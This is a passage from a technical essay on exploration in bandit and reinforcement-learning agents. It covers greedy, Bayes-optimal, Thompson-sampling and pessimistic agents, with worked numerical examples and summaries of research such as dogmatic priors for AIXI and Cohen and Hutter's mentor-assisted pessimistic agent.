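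The condition is demanding because, as Kannan and colleagues point out, it implies that every linear policy, including the best one, uses each option with at least some fixed probability. It therefore cannot hold when one treatment is best for everyone, or in the safe-or-uncertain choice, where every round presents the same case.

With more than two options, or without covariate diversity, Bastani and colleagues can guarantee only that the greedy agent succeeds with some positive probability. Their Greedy-First algorithm therefore starts out greedy, checks whether the data on each option are gaining variety fast enough, and explores only if they aren't. *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit* (Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) presents another algorithm, which detects favourable contexts by itself. When it finds them, it acts mostly greedily, and its regret grows more slowly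 than log T.

Kannan and colleagues assume much less variety in the contexts. An adversary may choose them, as long as every feature then receives a little normal noise with standard deviation σ. If one set of d weights determines the rewards of all options, the greedy agent learns about the same weights whatever it chooses, so it needs no initial data. Its regret is then at most of order √(Td)/σ², up to logarithmic factors.

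If each option has its own weights, the agent first needs some observations of every option, though the number needed doesn't grow with T. Kannan and colleagues construct simple problems in which, with constant probability, an agent without these observations has regret that grows linearly in T. Noise varies the cases in which the agent takes an option, but the agent may still never take an option that it badly underrates.

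In a test by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, cited by Bastani and colleagues, the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. Other large experiments did find a need for exploration, according to Slivkins and colleagues. In their 2025 theory, greedy learning succeeds with linear rewards and sufficiently diverse contexts, but it can fail if the contexts vary in only a few dimensions. It fails in almost all problems where the only assumption is that similar contexts and options have similar rewards. Under that assumption, data from one kind of case are little help in predicting rewards in a very different one, so diverse contexts help much less.

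### Many good options

Having many options can also reduce the need for deliberate probing. An unlucky start can leave a greedy agent with the much worse of two unrelated options, but an agent with a hundred options that gives up on a good one can often find another that is nearly as good.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with at least √T options for T rounds, such as 100 options for 10,000 rounds. Online shops and drug developers often have this many options. The greedy agent tries each option once, then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far.

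Suppose each option pays 1 or 0, with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. About five of the 100 options then have a success probability above 0.95. By the ballot theorem, an option at exactly 0.95 has a one-half chance of keeping its running average above 0.9 forever, and better options have a higher chance. There is therefore a 98 percent chance that at least one option is better than 0.95 and has an average that never drops to 0.9. If such an option exists, the agent can't settle on one whose true success probability is below 0.9, because that one's average would eventually fall below the better option's. With only two options, the chance that such an option exists is 7 percent.

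Bayati and colleagues call this free exploration. For rewards of 1 or 0, they prove that a greedy algorithm choosing among k options over T rounds has regret at most of order max(k, T/k), up to logarithmic factors. With √T options, this bound is of order √T, which no algorithm can improve on by more than logarithmic factors. An agent with more options than that should pick about √T at random and ignore the rest. For other reward distributions the guarantee is weaker, though regret per round still approaches zero if k is large but well below T.

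In their simulations, greedy algorithms beat UCB, which kept returning to mediocre options to confirm their value. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor and Louëdec, 2021) proves similar near-optimal bounds for greedy agents that consider a random subset of the options, even when there are infinitely many options.

The result depends on good options being plentiful. The probability that an option is within ε of the best possible mean must be roughly proportional to ε. Suppose that 99 options succeed half the time and one succeeds 90 percent of the time. In one run out of ten, the best option fails on its only try and has an average of 0. Some other option has almost certainly succeeded by then, and its average will stay above 0, so the agent never returns to the best option and loses about 0.4 a round. Trying every option once at the start is also a kind of exploration, and it reduces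 total reward by about 50 in the example with evenly spread probabilities.

### Linear control with a little noise

Linear-quadratic control does have a dual effect. The system is the one from control theory, x′ = ax + bu + noise, now with both a and b unknown and a long horizon. For known a and b, the best controller applies a fixed feedback u = −kx, which turns the equation into

x′ = (a − bk)x + noise

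The noise keeps moving x, so the controller learns a − bk quickly without deliberate probing. But it learns nothing else, because if a pair (a, b) fits the data, so does (a + kδ, b + δ) for any number δ.

This ambiguity can cause lock-in. Suppose each step has cost x² + u², the noise has variance 1, and the controller estimates that a and b are both 1. Its best feedback under that model is k = 0.618, and the model predicts x′ = 0.382x + noise. If the true system has a = 0.691 and b = 0.5, it behaves identically under this feedback, but its best k is 0.382. The controller's average cost is then 1.618 per step, when it could be 1.528. Its data never contradict its model, which the literature on greedy bandits would call a decoy.

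A small random addition to each input breaks the ambiguity. If the addition has variance s, the squared error of the estimated model after T steps is about 1/(Ts), leaving out constants. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that the extra cost per step of a certainty-equivalent controller is at most proportional to the square of the model error, once that error is small. This is because the cost curve is flat at its minimum, so being slightly off costs very little. Total regret is then roughly

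T × 1/(Ts) + Ts = 1/s + Ts

The 1/s term is the regret from the remaining model error, and Ts is the regret from the noise. Their sum is smallest at s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. For a million steps, this gives a noise variance of 0.001 and regret on the order of 2,000. An earlier analysis of a more robust controller only bounded the extra cost linearly in the model error, which leads to regret of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million steps. Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first noticing that certainty equivalence plus noise reaches √T.

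*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proves that a cleverer way of exploring can't improve on the √T rate. Let D be the sum of the squared differences between the inputs the controller applies and those the best feedback would apply. These departures add about D to the total cost. Only they provide information about which pair (a, b) is right, so the remaining squared error is about 1/D, which adds about T/D to the cost over the whole run. Together the two add about D + T/D, which is at least 2√T however the controller chooses its departures.

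This ruled out the logarithmic regret that some researchers had conjectured. For a system with dₓ state variables and dᵤ inputs, the lowest achievable regret is of order √(dᵤ²dₓT), and certainty equivalence with random noise attains it up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't apply if the objective doesn't penalize inputs. In the scalar system, the best feedback is then k = a/b, which makes a − bk zero. Every pair (a, b) that fits the data gives this same k, so the learner doesn't need to know which pair is correct.

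The guarantees apply only after the most dangerous part of learning is over. Simchowitz and Foster assume an initial feedback controller that already stabilizes the system. Mania and colleagues require a small initial model error, and note that a robust controller tolerates larger errors. These results therefore don't cover the poorly informed controllers that are prone to turn-off.

### Sparse rewards and rare events

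In all these settings, an agent can learn something useful without a long run of actions that look bad. With covariate diversity, the agent keeps using both options because ordinary cases differ enough to call for each. When good options are plentiful, trying each option once is usually enough to find a good one. In a linear system, changing a single input slightly gives information about b and does little harm to performance.

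Slivkins and colleagues argue that success under such conditions has little to do with the greedy algorithms themselves. In the problems without decoys where greedy learning works, any other algorithm also works if it stops taking an option once the data have established the option's mean reward and shown that it is inferior. In 2026, Banihashem and colleagues still listed results on diverse linear contexts and on many near-optimal options among the main positive results for greedy learning.

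Random noise fails badly when a reward comes only after many correct steps. Simchowitz and Foster note that for general reinforcement learning with a finite set of states, learning time under such noise can grow exponentially with the horizon. For example, a corridor might have 20 rooms, each with one door leading onward and one leading back to the start, and a reward only at the end. An agent that picks doors at random reaches the reward about once in a million attempts.

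The problem gets worse if the wrong doors give a small reward. An agent that takes the door it estimates to be best 90 percent of the time, and otherwise picks at random, may then choose each right door with a probability of only 0.05. At that rate, it completes the corridor about once in 10²⁶ attempts. An agent that remembers which doors sent it back and deliberately tries the others needs at most 21 attempts.

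Rare events weaken the guarantees for varied contexts too. The regret bound of Bastani and colleagues is proportional to 1/λ₀². If a feature lies between −1 and 1 and is nonzero in only one case in 10,000, λ₀ can be at most 0.0001. The corresponding bound of Slivkins and colleagues is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest context. Both are upper limits, so actual regret may be far lower, since mistakes in rare cases add little to the total as long as no single mistake causes a very large loss.

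The bandit guarantees require bounded average rewards and noise in which extreme values are very unlikely. A treatment that causes a loss of 1,000 in one case out of 10,000 has an average loss of 0.1 per case. A doctor who gives it to 1,000 patients has a 90 percent chance of seeing no such loss.

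## Ideal Bayesian agents that stop exploring

Greedy agents sometimes stop collecting information too early because they put no value on it. An agent that calculates exactly what each observation is worth over its whole future, and acts on the result, can also stop exploring, and sometimes the option it has given up is the better one. Whether that is an error depends on the weight the agent gives to future rewards and on its prior beliefs.

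### Planning over beliefs

An agent that does this uses Bayes-adaptive planning, which treats the agent's belief as part of the state and is the counterpart of optimal dual control. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits the formulation to Duff (2002). The agent can calculate from its belief how likely each observation is, and Bayes' rule then determines the next belief.

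The enlarged problem has known dynamics, so ordinary planning can in principle solve it, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out. The solution is the best course of action given the agent's prior, the belief it starts with.

### The safe-or-uncertain choice, solved

Suppose the agent discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 a round, so that a reward 69 rounds away counts about half as much as one now. Taking the safe option forever is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Let p be the belief that the uncertain option is good. A try succeeds with probability s = 1/4 + p/2. A success raises the belief to p⁺ = 3p/(1 + 2p), and a failure lowers it to p⁻ = p/(3 − 2p). The value of the best plan is

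V(p) = max{50, s + 0.99[sV(p⁺) + (1 − s)V(p⁻)]}

The 50 is a constant because the agent learns nothing from the safe option. If the agent prefers that option now, it will have the same belief next round and so prefer that option again.

Each success triples the odds that the option is good, and each failure divides them by three. Only the difference between successes and failures matters, so the best plan is to keep trying the option until failures exceed successes by a fixed number. Starting from a belief of 0.2, the expected return is 53.69 if that number is two, compared with 52.97 for one and 53.67 for three. The optimal agent therefore tries the option at once, which the greedy agent never does, and gives up once failures lead by two. It gets about three quarters of the possible gain, since an agent that knew from the start whether the option was good would expect 55.

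If the option is bad, the agent gives up after four tries on average. If it is good, successes usually pull ahead and the agent stays with it, but an unlucky start can end the experiment. Let q be the probability that failures ever get one ahead of successes. Either the first try fails, or it succeeds and failures must then make up two, so

q = 1/4 + (3/4)q²

and q = 1/3. Getting two ahead means doing this twice, which has probability (1/3)² = 1/9. In one case out of nine, then, the optimal agent abandons the better option and loses 0.25 a round from then on.

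By its own lights it has done nothing wrong. When it gives up, its belief is 1/37, or 0.027, and below about 0.028 the option isn't worth trying even once. Among the options it abandons, one in 37 is good, and going back to look for that one would cost slightly more than finding it is worth. A more patient agent would draw the line elsewhere:

| Discount factor | Belief below which the agent never tries the option | Excess of failures at which it gives up | Probability of missing out on a good option |
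|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | never starts | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.99 | 0.028 | 2 | 1/9 |
| 0.999 | 0.003 | 5 | 1/243 |

For patient agents, the threshold is roughly 3(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It gets very small but never reaches zero, so any fixed γ below 1 leaves some risk of permanent lock-in.

This stopping is not a form of caution either. If the agent knew that the option's average reward was 0.35, it would never try it. If the agent is uncertain but expects the same average, it tries the option, because it can drop it after a few rounds if it is bad and keep it for hundreds if it is good.

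### The Gittins index

John Gittins showed that, for a large class of problems, an agent with several uncertain options can rate each one separately instead of planning for every combination of beliefs about them. Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index* that the idea is to compare each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. In a repeated choice, an option's Gittins index is the fixed payment per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking it forever and trying the option at least once more, with the right to switch to the payment later.

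A policy is optimal if and only if it always takes an option with the highest index. At a belief of 0.2, the uncertain option has an expected reward of 0.35 but an index of 0.70, so the agent should try it even if the safe option paid 0.69. One failure lowers the index to 0.62, and a second lowers it to 0.494, just under the 0.5 that the safe option actually pays.

Looking one step ahead doesn't give the same ranking as the indices. In an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent has a prize of 10 in hand and may open two boxes at a cost of 1 each, keeping only the best prize. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one box, box 1 would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But the agent can open the other box if the first is empty, which makes starting with box 2 worth 11.4, against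 11.3 for starting with box 1. The indices, 13 for box 2 and 12 for box 1, correctly put box 2 first. The difference in value is small here, but it can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

The theorem requires that the options be independent and that an option's state change only when the agent takes it. Different prices for the same product are not independent, because a sale at one price is also evidence about demand at the others.

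### Sellers who never learn the best price

Economists found the same behaviour in the 1970s. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who chooses among a finite set of prices without knowing the demand. The seller experiments optimally and discounts future profit. Rothschild showed that this seller may not learn the true demand and may settle permanently on a worse price.

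An optimal seller can stop learning even when it can charge any price in a range, rather than only those on a short list. Harrison and colleagues describe a 1984 paper by Andrew McLennan in which such a seller knows that one of two straight demand lines is correct. For some pairs of lines, the optimal seller's prices converge with positive probability to the price where the lines cross and a sale reveals nothing about which is correct. The greedy seller in Harrison and colleagues' own model also gets stuck at that price, so planning ahead doesn't always prevent this kind of lock-in. McLennan's result requires discounting, and Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, likewise traced incomplete learning to discounting in a general class of bandit problems.

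### A belief that forbids exploration

All these agents give up on an option after weighing the evidence they have against what they would lose by collecting more. A prior can also stop an agent from ever collecting the evidence. The clearest demonstration concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and meant to be as general as possible. Its prior gives some weight to every environment that a computer program can generate, typically more to those with shorter programs. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under its current belief, which no real computer can calculate.

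In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted average reward. They prove that for any computable policy π, any prior ξ of AIXI's kind and any small number ε > 0, there is another prior ξ′ of the same kind that favors π. Under ξ′, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one as long as the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing with π under ξ is above ε.

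The construction uses a hypothetical environment ν. It behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and after the first deviation it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior mixes the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Relative to each other, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε). While the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so no observation can shift these weights. Deviating brings nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth more than ε, so the agent keeps following π. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 percent sure that deviating would bring nothing, and following π never changes that estimate.

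In the safe-or-uncertain choice, a much less dogmatic prior is enough to stop exploration. If the agent gives weight h to the hypothesis that taking the uncertain option even once makes all rewards zero forever, trying that option is worth (1 − h) × 53.69. This is less than the safe option's 50 once h exceeds about 7 percent. The safe option gives the same reward whether or not the hypothesis is true, so its results never reduce h. If h is above 1/11, or about 9 percent, the agent won't try the uncertain option however patient it is, because a more patient agent also puts more value on the future rewards it could lose.

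Like a greedy agent's decoy, this hypothesis correctly predicts everything the agent actually sees. The agent's prior can still include the true environment, so the problem differs from one caused by a prior that omits it.

Because of the condition on rewards, the agent may deviate from π if the expected future reward from following it falls below ε, since it then has little left to lose. A growing error similarly forces a cautious controller to act. A policy that yields moderate rewards never triggers this. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each wrong one. A suitable dogmatic prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. Short-sightedness is often the reason an agent fails to explore, but they note that AIXI does succeed at such tasks if it cares only about the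 next reward, since no threat of lasting punishment can then deter it.

### Is the prior to blame?

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, because its merits depend on the prior. An agent that is optimal under one universal prior can score almost as low as possible under another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, is nearly optimal under some universal prior. Leike (2016) says in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that these results seriously challenge Hutter's 2005 claim that AIXI could be expected to be universally optimal.

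Leike and Hutter call dogmatic priors unnatural, and their theorem proves only that such priors exist, so it is no evidence that a sensible designer would end up with one. But it is hard to say what makes a prior natural. AIXI's prior depends, in effect, on a choice of programming language, since that choice decides which environments have short programs. One could require that programs translate to and from some reference language with few extra bits, but the dogmatic prior can pass this test. With ε = 0.01, running the reference language's programs takes only 7 extra bits, and translating in the other direction also takes few if the reference language and the dogma are both simple to describe. The test also doesn't settle who picks the reference language.

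The choice of language matters far less for pure prediction. When the sequence is computable, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the predictor receives the same data whatever it predicts. An acting agent's prior also influences which data it gets, so a bad prior can keep the agent from seeing the data that would correct it.

A stronger reason not to blame only odd priors is a result by Laurent Orseau, reported by Leike, that holds for every prior of this general kind. Orseau calls it the "good enough effect". In one environment, one action gives a reward of 1/2 and another leads through a long stretch of zero rewards back to the start. The stretch lengthens over time, so that it always takes up nearly all of the future the agent cares about. A Bayesian agent eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour accurately, so it must at some point stop making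 the detour. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards the detour leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent has no reason to try the detour again, so from then on its value stays 1/2 below the best possible.

The agent in Orseau's proof may still be behaving sensibly. To catch every such change, it would have to keep giving up reward to take detours that have never been useful. The result does show that no prior is good enough to make a Bayes-optimal agent succeed in every computable environment.

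In some narrower classes of environment, a Bayes-optimal agent does approach the best possible value. This holds if its prior covers only environments with finitely many states where it can always get from any state to any other, and if its effective horizon, the stretch of future that matters to it, keeps growing. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still lock the agent into a suboptimal policy. In the safe-or-uncertain choice, for example, lengthening the agent's horizon by raising its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.991 would bring the threshold below its belief of 0.027, and it would return to the option it had abandoned.

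### Why Thompson sampling keeps looking

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses the same belief to draw one environment at random, each with the probability the belief assigns to it. The agent acts as if that environment were the true one, and after a while it draws again. In the safe-or-uncertain choice, an agent that redraws every round starts by taking the uncertain option a fifth of the time. At the belief of 1/37, where the Bayes-optimal agent gives up, it still takes the option about once in 37 rounds. These occasional tries eventually show that the option is good if it is, and otherwise become rarer but never stop.

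Leike proves that this works for any countable list of environments that includes the true one, whatever positive weights the prior assigns. The expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible one shrinks to zero, a property called asymptotic optimality in mean. The full proof is statistical, but Leike's intuition for it sorts the environments the agent might draw by what they promise:

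- Some have optimal policies that also do well in the true environment. The true environment is one of them, so the probability of drawing from this group doesn't vanish.
- Others promise too much. When the agent acts on one of these, the rewards come out lower than predicted and its weight falls.
- Others promise too little. Acting on one of these may never expose it, but the agent sometimes draws from the good group instead, and the rewards are then better than the pessimistic environment predicted.

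A dogmatic hypothesis belongs in the last group. Even if it has a weight of 99 percent, about one draw in a hundred picks another hypothesis, and the agent can then break the rule and find out whether the punishment is real. If it is real, the agent finds out by being punished, so asymptotic optimality can be dangerous to aim for.

The guarantee also gives no convergence rate, and continued exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike describes a bandit in which one option is known to give a reward of 1 − ε, one of n others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With n = 100, ε = 0.005 and a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent is clearly right to take the known option forever, even though it never learns which option is best. It loses 0.5 over a hundred rounds, while Thompson sampling tries about fifty options before it finds the best one and loses about 50.

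### Rational stopping, bad priors and short horizons

An agent may keep taking the safe option for different reasons. It may have tried the other option, seen two more failures than successes, and concluded that further tries weren't worthwhile. It may assign a 10 percent probability to being ruined if it tries the other option. Or it may not plan far enough ahead.

Suppose an agent will face the choice for hundreds of rounds but plans only nine rounds ahead each time. Starting from a belief of 0.2, it never tries the uncertain option, because nine rounds are too few to make up for the reward it expects to lose by learning. Ten rounds would be just enough if it didn't discount within them. Since the agent learns nothing, its belief stays the same and it makes the same choice in the next round. This is the counterpart of turn-off in the cautious controller, which at every step takes the action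 that would be correct if only one step remained. It is an error by the agent's own standards, since a longer plan would yield more expected reward under the same belief and discount factor, and more computation can fix it.

More computation would not help either the agent that fears ruin or the agent that gave up after two net failures, because each plan is already optimal given the agent's belief. Nothing in the planning therefore distinguishes a bad prior from a rational decision to stop. The agents differ in how far their beliefs have been tested against evidence. The agent that gave up reached its belief of 1/37 by trying the option, and a designer who ran many such agents could check whether about one in 37 of the abandoned options really was good. The agent that fears ruin will never try the option, so its designer has no such record and has to judge the 10 percent on other grounds,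 such as what is known about similar options.

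## Pessimistic and risk-averse agents

Greedy and Bayes-optimal agents both act on expected reward, so uncertainty alone never makes them avoid an action. Designers who worry about accidents often want an agent that avoids actions because they might go badly. Such agents resemble the cautious controller more closely than a greedy agent does, and some of them turn off completely.

### Ignorance and chance

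Researchers create this reluctance in two ways that people often confuse. A pessimistic agent judges an action by how it would turn out under the worst model the agent still considers plausible. A risk-averse agent judges an action by the low end of its return distribution, even when the agent knows that distribution exactly.

Three slot machines show how pessimism differs from risk aversion. Machine A tosses a fair coin every round and pays 2 or nothing. Machine B pays the same amount every round, but the agent doesn't know whether that amount is 2 or 0 and thinks both equally likely. Machine C always pays 0.9. A pessimist prefers A to C because it knows that A pays 1 on average, but it rejects B, which might pay nothing forever. A risk-averse agent that looks only at the next round rejects both A and B, because each has a 50% chance of paying nothing in that round. The agent could find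 out what B pays by trying it once, but A's payoffs would still vary however often it played.

Pessimism resembles cautious control more closely than risk aversion does. A cautious controller weakens its input because it is uncertain about b, not because of the system's noise, which more knowledge cannot remove.

The match isn't perfect. The cautious controller averages over its belief and never looks for the worst case. It holds back because it minimizes a squared error, which penalizes a wide spread of outcomes. Its one-step formula would be the same if b took a fresh random value at every step, with mean μ and variance σ², even though there would then be nothing to learn about b. The cautious law therefore treats uncertainty that it could reduce by learning in the same way as permanent randomness.

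### The worst case among plausible models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a pessimistic agent for very general environments. Like AIXI, it is an idealised agent that no real computer could run in full. It starts with a list of possible models, which must include the true one, and a prior belief over them. At every step it does the following:

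1. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models from most to least probable and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a number β between 0 and 1.
3. For each policy, it calculates the expected discounted reward under each of these models and keeps the lowest figure.
4. It follows the policy whose lowest figure is highest.

The number β sets the degree of pessimism. With β near 0, the agent considers only the most probable model and is certainty-equivalent. With β near 1, even a very improbable model can determine what the agent does.

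In the safe-or-uncertain choice, suppose the agent's belief that the uncertain option is good were 0.75 instead of 0.2. The option's expected reward is then 0.625, above the safe option's 0.5, so a greedy agent takes it. A 70% pessimist does too, because the model in which the option is good alone has more than 70% of the belief. An 80% pessimist must also include the model in which the option is bad. In that model, the option gives a reward of 1 only a quarter of the time, so the agent takes the safe option. It learns nothing about the uncertain option, so its belief stays at 0.75 and it makes the same choice in every later round.

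Making this agent more patient doesn't get it to try anything but the safe option, however many rounds remain. A policy that always takes the safe option is worth 0.5 a round under both models, while any policy that tries the other option even once is worth less than that if the other option is bad. The agent ignores the possible gain if that option is good, because it judges each policy by its worst case.

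This is turn-off in the full sense, because the agent's own choice cuts off the data that would correct it and nothing restarts learning. Uncertainty causes the turn-off, since the same agent would accept an option that it knew to succeed 62.5 percent of the time. The loss persists, at 0.25 a round in three cases out of four. By the agent's own belief, trying the option once would raise its expected reward by 0.125 and also provide information, so the agent would not have to give up expected reward to learn.

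The 70% pessimist can get stuck too. If its first try fails, its belief drops to 1/2, its worst case now includes the bad model, and it stops for good. An early success delays this, but the agent still quits as soon as failures outnumber successes by one. When the option is good, this happens one time in three. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same starting belief and a discount factor of 0.99 would continue until failures outnumbered successes by five, and would abandon a good option only once in 243 cases.

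Cohen and Hutter trace pessimism about models to Heger's 1994 algorithm, which maximises the worst possible return. They also cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The parameter β allows this agent to be less pessimistic.

### Avoiding what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter accept the loss of exploration because they want an agent that avoids disasters its designers can't describe in advance. Let E be any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause E. The designers don't have to specify E. The theorem holds if a program within certain limits of time and memory could recognise E from the agent's history, and the agent's list includes every model within the same limits.

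The proof uses an imaginary environment, μ_E, that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. As with the threat in a dogmatic prior, no observation before E can change the relative probability of the two environments. If μ_E has a probability above 1 − β, it must be among the models the agent considers, because the probabilities of all the others sum to less than β. Every action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another action, or asks for help if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

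The remaining danger is that misleading observations lower the agent's belief in the true environment, and with it the belief in μ_E, until μ_E drops out. For a Bayesian agent, the probability that its belief in the truth ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. This gives the bound in the theorem:

probability that the agent is the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / (starting probability of μ_E)

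For example, suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 1 percent to the true environment and a thousandth of that, or 0.00001, to μ_E. To keep the risk below 1 percent, β has to be at least 0.9999999. The required β can be less extreme if the agent first watches someone else act. If watching raises its belief in the true environment to one half, a β of 0.999995 is enough for the same guarantee.

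With β that close to 1, any hypothesis with a probability above a few in a million can block an action. In the safe-or-uncertain choice, a Bayes-optimal agent had to give ruin a weight of about 7 percent before it refused to explore, while a 99% pessimist refuses at 1 percent.

The guarantee also covers good events, because the proof does not depend on E being bad. The first successful use of a new treatment is as unprecedented as the first fatal one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause either on its own.

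### A mentor who does the exploring

To get round this, Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, a human or trusted policy that the agent can let decide for it. The agent has beliefs about how the mentor behaves as well as about the environment. At each step it draws one model of each at random, with the probability its beliefs assign, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both models were right. The mentor chooses the action if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Several other designs for safe exploration also let the agent ask for help.

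In the safe-or-uncertain choice, suppose the 80% pessimist knows that its mentor always takes the uncertain option. The agent's worst-case value is 0.5. Three times out of four it draws the model in which the uncertain option is good, where the mentor would earn 0.75. If the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, one of the choices Cohen and Hutter suggest, it is smaller than the 0.25 gap between these values an eighth of the time. The agent then hands control to the mentor about once in eleven rounds. If the mentor's first try succeeds, the agent's belief that the option is good rises from 75% to 90%, above the 80% threshold, and the agent starts taking the uncertain option itself. If the option is bad, the agent draws the good model less and less often as failures accumulate, and eventually stops asking the mentor.

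As in Thompson sampling, the random draw makes the agent sometimes consider a hypothesis that the worst case ignores. But the experiment happens only if the mentor is willing to run it. A mentor that always takes the safe option would earn 0.5 in both models, so the agent never has a reason to ask and its belief stays at 0.75.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can do better than its mentor when the mentor's behaviour is varied enough. If the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however close β is to 1. But for large enough β, the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. These performance results do not include a rate of convergence. No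 general regret bound is possible in environments with traps, which are states from which an agent cannot recover its earlier prospects.

### The lower of two estimates

Many deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks to learn policies, are pessimistic for a more mundane reason. In an actor-critic agent, the critic is a network that estimates Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s. The actor is the policy, and training adjusts it towards actions with high estimates.

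This arrangement exaggerates values. Suppose ten actions are all worth 10 and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 11.5 on average, and that is the action the actor moves towards. The critic also learns from its own estimates of later states, so the exaggeration spreads to earlier ones. In 2018 Fujimoto and colleagues introduced a widely copied remedy in an algorithm called TD3. It trains two critics that start from different random weights and uses the lower of their estimates:

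target = reward + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂)

Here γ is the discount factor, and both estimates are for the next state and action. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, does the same.

Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, pointed out that this minimum contains a penalty for uncertainty. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them, which is also their standard deviation. If both critics rate one action at 10, its score is 10. If they rate another at 8 and 16, the average is 12 but the score is 8. The actor moves towards the first action, so the agent collects little of the data about the second that could correct the critics' disagreement.

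Ciosek and colleagues call this pessimistic underexploration. It gets worse as training goes on, because the actor's random variation narrows around whatever peak it finds, even if that peak exists only in the lower estimate. When an estimate is too high, by contrast, the agent tries the action and discovers the error. They plotted the critic for six states from training runs on a simulated four-legged robot, and one of the six clearly shows the problem. This is evidence that the problem can occur in practice, but it gives little idea of how often.

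Their remedy separates the policy that gathers data from the policy being learned. The data-gathering policy favours actions with a high upper estimate, the average plus several standard deviations, while the learned policy still trains on a lower estimate. On a simulated humanoid, this scored 5,033 against 4,586 for SAC. It made no difference on one of the other four robots, and on another the results were too variable to compare. Automatic tuning set the learned policy's estimate 3.65 standard deviations below the average, compared with 1 for the usual minimum, so optimism while exploring evidently didn't remove the need for pessimism in training.

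How much pessimism is best depends on the task. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an optimistic and a pessimistic version of one algorithm on two simulated robots. The optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and the pessimistic one on Hopper, which has a single leg. They then let a bandit algorithm switch between the two settings during training, and this outperformed methods with a fixed setting. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) explains that the "optimistic" setting here is the average of the critics' estimates, and warns that real optimism can make exploration too aggressive.

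More recent work suggests that much of this pessimism compensated for unstable networks. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, trained over 15,000 agents, with a final comparison on 40 simulated control tasks. They used larger critics, kept them stable by other means such as normalising each layer and periodically resetting the networks, and replaced the minimum with the average. Putting the minimum back was among the most damaging changes they tested. Removing a separate optimistic exploration policy lowered performance by about 10 percent, but with the largest critics that policy brought no benefit.

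These experiments show that a designer can control exaggerated estimates without penalising every action on which the critics disagree. They leave unclear how much of the gain from dropping the minimum came from better exploration, because the minimum also distorts the values from which the agent learns.

The minimum is still used. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends it by arguing that underestimation may slow improvement, while overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only appear to have high value. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) keeps the pessimistic estimate and adds a second actor so that the agent tries more varied actions.

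Few of these agents turn off as the 80% pessimist does. TD3 adds random noise to its actions, and SAC is rewarded for keeping its policy random, so both keep getting some data about actions close to the ones they prefer. Ciosek and colleagues object that this randomness only stops the variation from collapsing to zero and doesn't direct the agent towards the actions it knows least about.

### When no more data will come

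The case for pessimism is much stronger in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as past treatments and their results, and can't gather more. The agent is then like the cautious controller at its last step, when new information has no value.

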